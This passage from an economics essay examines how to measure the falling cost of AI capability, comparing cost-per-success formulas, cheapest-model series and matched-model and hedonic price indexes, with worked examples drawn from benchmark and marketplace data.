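where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. A user who keeps trying needs 1/R attempts on average. Suppose the old model, at one cent an attempt, succeeded 30 percent of the time and the new one, at two cents, succeeds 90 percent of the time. The cost per success has then fallen from 3.3 cents to 2.2, although each attempt costs twice as much. If the success rate had less than doubled, it would have risen.

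Dividing cost by the success rate can show that a model with a low price per token is expensive per completed task. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5 percent right. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5 percent right. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer and the larger one about 39,000, so the larger model could be priced 13 times as high per token and still cost less per correct answer.

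The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR found that models tend to fail the same tasks every time, so the formula can be badly wrong. For example, in Erol and colleagues' data on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.0011 an attempt and was right a third of the time, while o3-mini cost $0.02 and was right 77 percent of the time. Dividing cost by success rate gives a third of a cent per success for Llama and 2.6 cents for o3-mini.

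Simple division ignores the problems that a model never solves. Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times on every problem and charged $20 for a human expert when all eight attempts failed. On that basis the average problem cost $10.67 with Llama and $2.03 with o3-mini, which makes Llama about five times as expensive, although it is the cheaper model by simple division. Llama's figure is almost exactly what the expert fees alone would average if 16 of 30 problems went unsolved.

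### Recognising success and paying for mistakes

Retrying until an answer is right also assumes that someone can recognise a right answer at no cost. Software that must pass automatic tests comes close to this, but legal advice does not. Erol and colleagues had a small model guess at random on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. A guess is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so the guesser's cost was $0.0002 a question. The best real model's was $8.07, including the experts for questions it couldn't solve. Yet a user who can't recognise the right answer gains nothing from the guesser. A very low cost per success is therefore suspect when the model scores near chance. One remedy is to count a success only when the model answers correctly several times in a row. If the rule required three correct answers, a guesser would succeed once in 64 times.

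When checking costs money, each attempt costs C plus the price of the check. If a person charges $1 to check an answer, the model that succeeds 30 percent of the time costs $3.37 per success and the one that succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $1.13, with tokens accounting for only a few cents of either figure.

If nobody checks, the user accepts some wrong answers and bears the consequences. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add these to the running cost. Leaving aside delays, each answer costs

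C + λ(1 − R)

where λ is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest more than $100 for a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 for an online shop's search engine.

Counting the cost of mistakes can reverse a ranking based on cost per success. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one small Qwen model with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, it used 8,728 tokens per question and got 77.1 percent right. Without reasoning, it used 1,943 tokens and got 53.0 percent right. Reasoning took about three times as many tokens per correct answer, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens it added only 0.68 cents per question and prevented 24 mistakes per hundred questions, so it was worth using if a mistake cost more than 2.8 cents. Zellinger and Thomson found a similar threshold of 1 cent when they compared six models on hard mathematics questions,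 though it rose to $10 if each minute of waiting cost $10.

When mistakes are expensive, a more accurate model can lower the full cost of a task even if it costs more to use. Anyone building a price index for completed work therefore has to specify the cost of a mistake, or at least state that they assume it is zero.

### Agents and human wages

For long jobs, it is natural to compare an agent's cost with a person's pay. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50 percent time horizon, divided by that horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however long the agent takes.

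Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate the hourly cost of AI agents. At their most economical, agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Ord cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on o1, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

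The objection to Ord's method is that it divides the wrong amount, because the spending in METR's chart is a cap on what any one task may cost. A model reaches a horizon of an hour and a half partly by succeeding at some much longer tasks, so the cap has to be high enough to cover those, even though a typical task costs far less. A later analysis of METR's individual runs puts GPT-5's median cost at $1.29 when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. Successes near each leading model's horizon cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend.

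The reply has the stronger argument about method, but its 3 percent figure covers only successful runs. At a 50 percent horizon, a buyer also pays for about one failure per success. This raises the cost to 6 percent if failures cost as much as successes, and higher if failing agents keep going until their budgets run out. The total would still be well below a person's wage, excluding the cost of checking the work.

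Neither side follows a fixed level of capability, because each new model is tested on longer tasks. Denain makes this objection to Ord, pointing out that every model in the comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the data can't show how cheap the same work became later. On Denain's fastest trend, the cost of a task falls from $50,000 to $500 in two years. Gundlach and colleagues found on benchmarks that running the best model can become more expensive while a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. The dispute over hourly costs is therefore about where a price series starts and has little bearing on how fast it falls.

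### Why token counts need regular measurement

Zhu tried to measure the cost of completed tasks across the market by multiplying each model's list price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the index, which hold capability constant over different stretches of time, gave these results:

| Months covered | Estimated yearly change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
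| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 4.3-fold rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 2.2-fold rise | 15% fall to 5.8-fold rise |
| March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

The estimates differ in direction, and every interval includes zero change. Zhu attributes this mainly to the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied to every earlier month. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. For any one model, the estimated cost per task can change only when its list price does, so the series would miss the saving if a provider made a model more concise.

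Thin coverage must also matter, because Zhu's figures include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in the data behind Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). The figures are not evidence for or against the thirteenfold yearly fall that study reports.

Zhu asks for token counts month by month. Testers would need to run the same tasks on every model in the index each month, with the same tools and stated reasoning efforts. They would need to keep some tasks unpublished so that developers can't train on them. For each attempt, they would record input, cached, reasoning and output tokens separately, along with that day's prices and whether the attempt succeeded. Running each task several times would show which failures a retry can fix. Whenever the tasks or the software changed, testers would need to run both versions for a month so that the change isn't mistaken for a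 price movement.

Running full benchmarks every month would be expensive. Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run o1 on its seven benchmarks, and testing a hundred models a month at that cost would come to $3.3 million a year. Running only a sample of the questions would be cheaper. If the standard deviation of token use across questions is about equal to the mean, a sample of 100 questions estimates the mean with a standard error of 10 percent. That is precise enough to detect a doubling in a model's token use, but not a drift of a few percent a month.

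## Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score

Researchers can apply the cheapest-route method once they know how each model scores and what it costs to run. This method produced the fastest published declines in cost, including the thirteenfold yearly fall.

### The procedure

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. List every model that reaches the score, with a separate entry for each reasoning effort or token limit at which it does so. Record the date each entry went on sale and what it cost to run.
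3. For each date t, find the lowest cost among the entries on sale by then. Call this C(t).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that cost, ln C(t) = a − xt, with t in years. Here x is the log rate.
5. Repeat with other scores and other benchmarks.

On a chart, C(t) looks like a staircase. It stays flat until a cheaper entry arrives or a provider cuts a price, and then it drops. It rises only if a provider raises a price or withdraws a model.

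A reasoning model needs several entries because, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains, such models do better on many tasks when someone spends more on running them. CatalystNeuro's August 2026 blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scores 33.9 at low effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at extra-high effort on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's weighted average of nine tests. If the fixed level is 37.4, the score of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Luna qualifies at high effort but not at low. Testers who tried only extra-high effort would still count Luna, but at a higher cost than necessary. If they tried many settings on new models but only one on old models, the series would fall too fast, because only the old prices would include that unnecessary cost.

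Token limits raise the same problem. A low limit makes a run cheaper, but it also lowers the score by cutting some answers off.

Researchers can't shorten step 3 by looking only at the models with the lowest list prices. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks. In 32 percent of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38 percent more to run across all the tasks.

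### A 900-fold fall from four models

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks, using prices per million tokens. The yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it was 40-fold. The 900-fold figure is for GPT-4o's score on the same exam, 53 percent. It comes from four models, each the cheapest so far when it came out:

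| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53% | $7.50 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | $6.00 |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | $2.19 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The line through the logarithms of these prices has a slope of about −6.8 a year, which is equivalent to a fall of about 900-fold per year (e^6.8 ≈ 900). The price fell about 63-fold in seven months, so the yearly rate is an extrapolation of that pace over another five months.

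Most of the drop comes from Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53 percent. If it had scored one point lower, it would not have qualified, and the next models to set a record low price in Epoch AI's data would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. The same calculation would then have given a fall of about 150-fold a year.

A small change in the threshold has an even larger effect. Lowering it by 3 points, to GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50 percent, reduces the fitted yearly price decline from 900-fold to about 47-fold. The series now starts in November 2023 at $15 and still ends with Phi 4 at the same price as before. The rate is lower largely because the series covers 13 months instead of seven.

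Shorter series tend to show faster price declines across the study's 21 series. In the six that run for less than a year from the first record low to the last, prices fall by about 180-fold to 900-fold a year. In the 15 longer series, they fall by 9-fold to about 170-fold a year. The three shortest series have the three fastest rates, and all three begin with GPT-4o and end with Phi 4.

The fast rates may still be right, because the short series also cover the most recent months of the study, when prices may have been falling faster. Epoch AI warned, though, that it was less clear those falls would persist. A single cheap model can also determine the rate in a short series. Researchers can check for this by removing each model in turn, replacing it with the next cheapest, and refitting the line.

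Epoch AI also fitted its lines only to the record-low prices, which leaves out any months after the last record low when the price stayed flat. Fitting to the price on the 13th of every month from May 2024 to January 2025 instead lowers the 900-fold figure to about 600-fold. Monthly prices are better because a month in which nothing got cheaper is also evidence about the rate.

### The 2026 study

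Roodman's study, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, credits jointly to Emberson and Roodman, measures the cost of running a benchmark's questions instead of the price per token. It therefore counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, with data since 2023. Roodman and Bye give these average rates:

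| Group | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Levels that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same levels two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The gap between mathematics and games may exist because developers put more effort into mathematics. Software can check mathematical answers, which makes them convenient for training, and few customers pay to use a language model for chess. The price of one skill can therefore be a poor guide to the price of another, even when both come from the same models.

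An average rate can also hide uneven declines in cost. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A straight line fits this pattern poorly, and the same procedure would have given a much slower decline if the data had ended in spring 2026.

TechSpot gives the study's main GPQA Diamond threshold as 81.25 percent, while Roodman and Bye's example uses 75 percent. These may be the same level on two scales. A model that can answer 75 percent of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest would score, on average, 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 81.25 percent. If the two levels are the same, the 77 percent that OpenAI reported for o3-mini would be too low to qualify. Anyone repeating the study would need to know whether its scores include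 a correction for guessing.

Roodman and Bye also say that prices have fallen thirteenfold a year for five years, but the evidence for the first two years is coarser. TechSpot describes the figures from before 2023 as estimates from research and extrapolated trends. Epoch AI's 2025 data offer a rough check. In one series, the token price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score fell about 12-fold a year from November 2021 to October 2024. That is close to Roodman and Bye's rate, but the series contains only two prices from before 2023, both for GPT-3.

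### Why the fall slows as a level ages

Roodman and Bye say that two years after a model first reaches a level, the cost of reaching it falls half as fast as at the start, since 32 percent is about half of 66. The slowdown is greater in log rates, where the yearly rate drops from 4.3 to 1.5, little more than a third of its starting value.

If the log rate declined evenly between those two values, a price would fall about 350-fold in its first two years, compared with 169-fold at a steady thirteenfold a year. After that, it would fall more slowly than the average. Applying the thirteenfold rate to a new level would therefore underestimate how far the price falls at first and overestimate how fast it falls later.

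On the same assumption, the typical fall over 18 months would be about 135-fold, far less than the 725-fold fall from the January 2025 model to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut at the end of July could explain most of the difference. If the $0.0004 figure is based on Luna's price after the cut, the fall without the cut would be about 145-fold.

Roodman and Bye suggest that competition may explain the slowdown. The first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until rivals match it and technical improvements bring the cost down. Once the premium is gone, only further improvements lower the price. This explanation is reasonable, but a slowdown could also appear for other reasons.

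One possible cause is that the cheapest model on the market already reaches the old levels. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the series for MMLU scores of 43.9, 64.8 and 68 percent all end on 3 October 2024 with the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at $0.07 per million tokens. It scored 75 percent, well above all three levels. None of the three prices could then fall until someone sold a cheaper model, and developers may see little reason to build one for work that is already almost free. If this is the main cause, several old levels should share the same cheapest model, whereas if the main cause is competition, profit margins should shrink soon after a rival matches the first model to reach a level.

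A level's age is also hard to separate from the calendar date. In about three years of data, the only two-year-old levels are those that models first reached in 2023 or 2024, and the levels they first reached in 2026 are all still young. An unusually fast fall in the price of the newest models in 2026 would look like an effect of age. Comparing young and old levels within the same quarter would help separate the two.

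Because of the slowdown, the 47 percent average depends on how many recently reached levels are in the sample, and a series that keeps switching to new levels will keep recording their steep early falls. CatalystNeuro's post reports that the cost per task at one level of the Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. That is 56-fold in under six months, a pace that would exceed 3,000-fold in a year. The same post puts the fall over the past year at about thirtyfold, and a one-year fall can only be measured for levels reached at least a year ago. The 56-fold figure also covers the period of Luna's price cut, which accounts for a factor of five if Luna was the cheapest model in August.

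### Two coding benchmarks

Costs on two coding benchmarks, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot, fell faster than Roodman's average. In WeirdML, a model writes code for unusual machine-learning tasks (19 in the 2025 data) and improves it over five rounds of feedback. Matching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023 and about $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B by the summer of 2025. Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages and about a year of usable cost data.

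The calculation for both benchmarks begins with a price series for every fifth percentage point of accuracy. Dividing each series by its starting cost puts them all on the same footing, and a single line through the monthly values gives the time in which costs halve. The result depends on how the line treats points that lie off it:

| Benchmark | All error in cost | Error in both | All error in time |
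|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 2.4 months (33-fold a year) | 2.0 months (65-fold) | 1.7 months (146-fold) |
| Aider Polyglot | 2.4 months (31-fold) | 1.4 months (365-fold) | 1.0 months (about 3,200-fold) |

The usual estimate that costs halve about every two months comes from the middle column. All three columns would agree if the points lay exactly on a line. The ratio of the shortest halving time to the longest equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains, which is 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider Polyglot. The first column is the most natural choice for a price index because release dates are known to the day, while costs are known less precisely. It also gives nearly the same answer for both benchmarks.

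Even a 31-fold price decline per year is well above thirteenfold, and further above the 5- to 10-fold range of Gundlach and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because each series starts when a model first reaches the score and the WeirdML data cover only about two years, so the price decline had time to slow at only a few score levels.

The WeirdML costs are mostly from the summer of 2025, even for models released earlier. Companies that host open models may have charged more at first, so the series may show some of the fall in cost earlier than it happened. The Aider Polyglot data leave out many small, cheap models that could probably have reached the lower scores, so costs at those scores appear to fall more slowly than they did.

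The order of releases can also affect the measured rate. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day, so the series for 35 percent on WeirdML starts at o1-mini's cost. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the series would have started at its much higher cost and dropped steeply the next day. Monthly sampling reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the two releases could still fall on opposite sides of a sampling date. A better check is to start each series a month or a quarter later and see how much the rate changes.

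### Comparing AI with DNA sequencing, computing and electricity

Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given AI score has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples compare log rates. According to TechSpot, battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a log rate of 0.14 a year. AI's log rate of 2.56 is 18 times that. Dividing 2.56 by the other multiples gives the yearly falls they imply:

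| Technology | AI's multiple | Log rate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

TechSpot points out that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. The missing years make little difference for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, a log rate of 0.40, so AI's price has fallen 6.4 times as fast. For electricity, the missing decades began with the 1970s oil crises, and including them would probably widen the difference between its rate of price decline and AI's.

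A bigger problem is that AI's measured rate covers about three years, while the others are averages over decades, which mix fast and slow periods. DNA sequencing costs, for instance, fell much faster than their long-run average around 2008, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. A fairer comparison would use each technology's fastest three years, and AI might then have no lead over DNA sequencing.

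Two models with the same exam score also may not be equally useful, whereas a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station supplies it. But even if flaws in the benchmarks accounted for half of AI's log rate, the price would still have fallen twice as fast as the long-run average for sequencing and three times as fast as for computing. The slower rate for two-year-old levels is also 2.4 times the sequencing average. AI's price has therefore very probably fallen faster than the long-run price of any of these technologies, but it is much less certain that no technology has ever matched its pace.

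### Lucky scores and noisy costs

Picking the model with the lowest measured cost favors models whose costs were underestimated. Zou found that the number of reasoning tokens a model used could vary up to 9.7-fold between runs of the same query. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose every qualifying entry has a true cost of one cent a question, and measured costs vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.3 in logs. The lowest of five measurements will typically be about 0.7 cents, and the lowest of 100 about 0.47 cents. If the number of entries grows from five to 100, the series therefore falls by a third with no change in true costs.

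Scores have a similar problem, because a cheap model that passes the threshold by luck stays in the series until a cheaper one replaces it, and no later result corrects the mistake. Lucky passes do less harm if they bring every price drop forward by about the same amount of time, because the whole series then shifts earlier and its slope barely changes. But in a series with only four steps, one lucky pass can change the slope a lot.

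When many record-low costs come from models that barely reach the target score, some of those models may have passed by luck. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Phi 4 exactly tied GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and Claude 3 Haiku exactly tied GPT-4 at 33 percent. Some ties are expected even without luck, since cheap models are often only just good enough, so researchers need to retest the record-setters to check whether they really qualify. They can use one set of runs to choose the cheapest qualifying entry and a fresh set to measure its score and cost, dropping the entry if it fails the second test. Luck in the first set then doesn't affect the recorded cost. Only the few models that set a record need the extra testing.

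Retesting doesn't reveal contamination, because a model that has trained on the answers will pass again. A sharp price drop on a public benchmark suggests contamination if it doesn't appear on a newer or private benchmark of similar difficulty. It is also suspicious if the same small model causes sudden drops on several old benchmarks. Phi 4 is the last model in nine of the 21 series in Epoch AI's 2025 study. It may simply have been good value, but the study's rates depend heavily on whether Phi 4's scores reflect ability that carries over to new questions.

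### Cheap models that match on only one test

A model can reach a score legitimately and still be much weaker at other tasks. Phi 4 equals GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but in Epoch AI's data it scores below the original GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU. A buyer who replaced GPT-4o with Phi 4 because of the GPQA result would have got a less capable model for work that needs broad knowledge.

Requiring models to reach a given score on more than one benchmark limits this error. GPT-4o scored 53 percent on GPQA Diamond and 87 percent on MMLU. Among models with scores on both, the lowest price for matching GPT-4o on both stays at $6.00 from June 2024 until February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash lowers it to $0.18. Phi 4 never enters the series. However, fewer models have all the scores this stricter rule requires. DeepSeek-V3, for example, drops out because the data include no MMLU score for it.

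The index leaves out part of the cost of finished work, however many exams it includes. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of open-ended work to fall far more slowly than thirteenfold a year, because that cost also includes retries, supporting software and a person's approval. The reader gave no data, but arithmetic supports the point. If a person charges $1 to check each answer, a 725-fold fall in the model's cost, from 30 cents to $0.0004, lowers the total by only 23 percent, from $1.30 to just over $1.00.

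## Matched-model and hedonic price indexes

The cheapest-route method follows one model at a time, but a statistical agency that wants to split AI spending into price and quantity needs an index for the whole market, including the expensive models that many buyers choose. It can build a matched-model index, which compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price, or a hedonic index, which uses a regression to compare different models at the same quality. Zhu reports yearly price declines of both 7 and 40 percent from the same data, depending on which index is used.

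### Comparing each model with itself

To build a matched-model index, a statistician takes the models on sale in two consecutive months and averages their price relatives (new price over old), usually with a geometric mean. In logs, this is

change in log index = average of (log price this month − log price last month)

over the models on sale in both months. Adding up the monthly changes gives a long series. Nobody has to measure quality, because a model with the same parameters does the same work in both months.

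A matched-model index can't include a new AI model until its second month on sale, because the model has no price for the month before its launch. If the model launches with twice the capability of its rivals at the same price, the index never records that improvement, because it only counts the model's price changes after launch.

The method can still work if sellers cut the prices of older products when something better arrives. Suppose a new model does the same work as a $10 model for $5. If the older model's seller drops its price to $5 to keep its customers, the index records the fall. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, explain that the official US software index has relied on this kind of discounting. But if the seller keeps the price at $10 and the customers leave, the index doesn't change. Sales shifting to new models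 while continuing models keep their prices is a sign of this error.

Launch discounts cause a further error. When a developer introduces a model at a promotional price and later raises the price, the index counts the increase even though it never counted the initial discount as a decrease.

### Regressing price on capability

In a hedonic index, a new model counts from its first month. The statistician fits this equation to the price of every model in every month:

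log price = α + β × capability + δₜ + error

Here α sets the general level of prices. The price gradient, β, is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability. The month effect, δₜ, shifts the expected log price of every model in month t by the same amount, so the change in δ from one month to the next is the change in log price at constant capability.

The usual way to fit the equation is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Because each month has its own δ, the errors within a month must average zero. If they didn't, a different δ would fit better. Averaging the equation over the models on sale in month t therefore removes the error:

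average log price = α + β × average capability + δₜ

Subtracting the same equation for the month before gives

change in δ = (change in average log price) − β × (change in average capability)

The first part is the price term and the second, including its minus sign, is the quality term. A hedonic index can fall because the models on sale get cheaper on average, or because they get better without a matching rise in price. The quality term depends on how much more buyers pay for better models. If they pay no more, β is zero and an improvement in average capability doesn't affect the index.

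### An example with three models

| Model | Capability | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 1 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index shows no change, because A and B both kept their prices. It doesn't include C until month 3, when it can compare C's price with its month 2 price of $4. The cheapest-route method shows the price halving, because the cheapest way to get a capability of at least 1 cost $8 in month 1 and $4 in month 2.

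For the hedonic index, it is convenient to use logarithms to base 2, in which one unit is a doubling. The log prices of $4 and $8 are 2 and 3. The first step is to measure each model's distance from its month's average:

| Month | Model | Capability minus average | Log price minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.67 |
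| 2 | C | 1 | −0.33 |

The gradient β is the sum of the products of the last two columns, divided by the sum of the squared capability distances:

β = (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 0 − 0.33) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2

Each unit of capability therefore adds 0.2 doublings to the price. The average log price fell from 2.5 to 2.33, so the price term is −0.17. Average capability rose from 0.5 to 1, so the quality term is −0.2 × 0.5, or −0.1. Together they lower δ by 0.27 doublings. Since 2^(−0.27) is 0.83, the hedonic index falls about 17 percent.

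The hedonic index falls by much less than half because A and B are still on sale at their old prices and count as much as C. There is now little reason to buy B, since C is better and costs half as much. If the statistician left B out in month 2 because nobody bought it, β would still be 0.2 but the index would fall 34 percent. A hedonic index can therefore understate the price fall if it gives full weight to outdated models that few people use.

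The result also depends on β. In month 1 alone, one unit of capability doubles the price, so β is 1. In month 2 alone, β is zero. With these values, the formula for the change in δ gives falls of 37 percent and 11 percent, respectively.

### Zhu's results

Zhu applied both methods to 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The hedonic regression could use only models that also had benchmark scores, and 355 of those had a price by July 2026. Zhu fitted the regression to 13 months at a time and joined the results, which allows the price gradient to change. These are the yearly changes from January 2025 to July 2026:

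| Measure | Change in log price | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | −0.07 | 7% fall |
| Average list price of models on sale (price term) | +0.07 | 7% rise |
| Quality term | −0.58 | |
| Hedonic index | −0.51 | 40% fall |

The 95 percent interval for the hedonic price decline is 0.11 to 0.89, or 10 to 59 percent a year. Other defensible ways of building the capability scale and handling its errors give central estimates from 0.34 to 0.89, all well above the matched-model rate.

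The two 0.07 figures match by coincidence. The matched-model index fell because individual models got slightly cheaper, while the average list price rose because the set of models on sale changed. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. This improvement accounts for the whole hedonic decline, since the price term alone would have raised the index. In the three-model example, by contrast, most of the fall came from the price term.

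The decline also came in steps. The index fell by 0.15 in February 2025, 0.10 in May and 0.23 in September, and the February and September steps make up half of the total decline. Models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002 in any of these months. The September step coincides with the first recorded prices for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and it disappears when Zhu refits the regression without that month's new releases.

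The cause of the February step is less clear. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data that month, but eight of the 15 entrants were older models that the archive had not priced before. Refitting without the new releases removes only 57 percent of the step, so part of it may reflect better coverage. A statistician can check for this by separating newly released models from older ones newly added to the data.

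From January to July 2026, the hedonic index rose by 0.05, but the interval around that estimate also includes a fall. The average decline of 40 percent a year therefore combines a steep fall in 2025 with no clear movement in 2026.

Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token in the same data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the log of that price fell by 0.46 a year, slightly more slowly than the hedonic index. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84 a year. In the example, the lowest price fell faster than the hedonic index, but the index will fall faster if the cheapest model stays the same while many mid-priced models improve.

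### Buyers leave, but prices stay

Zhu had no sales figures for most models, so a model that nobody used counted as much as a popular one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. The data cover 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. The hedonic regression weights each version by the number of tokens sold and accounts for capability, speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it reasons before answering, and whether anyone can download it.

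| Measure | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Hedonic index, weighted by tokens | 71% fall |
| Average price paid per token | 17% fall |
| Matched-model index, unweighted | 14% fall |
| Matched-model index, weighted by tokens | 11% rise |

The weighted matched-model index rose because promotional launch prices ended for two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is the launch-discount error, and weighting by use made it worse. List prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weekly observations for paid models.

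In log rates, the average price paid fell by 0.19 a year and the hedonic index fell by 1.24. Buyers paid somewhat less per token, but most of the decline in the hedonic index came from getting better models for their money. The comparison is approximate because an average of dollar prices can move differently from an average of log prices.

Older models lost customers rather than getting cheaper. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model typically lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent a year later. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Anthropic's next model. Its price never changed, so a matched-model index would show no price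 change.

The paper's demand estimates suggest why sellers didn't cut the prices of older models to keep their market share. An increase of one standard deviation in capability is associated with about 15 times the share of tokens, while halving the price is associated with only about 1.6 times the share. The 1.6 figure is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't measure. Even so, cutting prices seems to be a weak way to compete with a much better model.

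This also means the price gradient may understate how much buyers value capability. It shows how much more sellers charge for a better model, which can be far less than the improvement is worth to a customer. Zhu notes that, in economic theory, the true cost of living falls at least as much as a hedonic index shows.

Token weights probably explain part of the gap between the 71 percent and Zhu's 40 percent. In a regression on 56 OpenRouter models in 2025, Zhu found that weighting by usage increased the estimated yearly price decline from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs. This is consistent with the three-model example, since buyers had mostly abandoned the outdated models. But the subset is small, and even its unweighted rate is far above Zhu's main estimate. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts.

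### The OECD index

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average fall of about 80 percent in two years in the OECD's own quality-adjusted index. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the fall 0.88 a year in logs, or 58 percent a year. That version of the index covers more than text. Here too, prices fell as new models arrived. Each month, on average, cheaper and better models replaced 30 percent of those offering the best performance for their price.

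The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the index for language models alone fell nearly 80 percent from January 2024 to April 2026. The total decline is similar to the other version's, but the period is five months longer, so the yearly rate is lower, at about 0.72 in logs or 51 percent. The two versions cover different products, so the lower rate doesn't show that the decline has slowed.

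The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the underlying database, defines a model's quality as a weighted average of its scores on several benchmarks, and its price as the average across every company that hosts it. The price can therefore fall when a cheap host joins, even if no existing host changes its price.

The note's adjustment for reasoning tokens appears to be inverted. If a model costs $10 per million output tokens and nine in ten of them are hidden reasoning, a million visible tokens cost $100, so the output price should be multiplied by 10. The note defines the multiplier as visible tokens divided by all output tokens, which is 0.1 and would lower the price to $1. This may be only a slip in the note, but if the index uses the formula as written, it greatly understates the price of reasoning models and would have fallen too fast as they spread. Anyone using the database can check by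 comparing a reasoning model's adjusted price with its list price.

### Official prices for software, chips and cloud services

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a matched-model index for software in the consumer price index. It replaces a product only when that product is no longer sold, and it does not adjust for quality. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the same software index in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), another main measure of US inflation.

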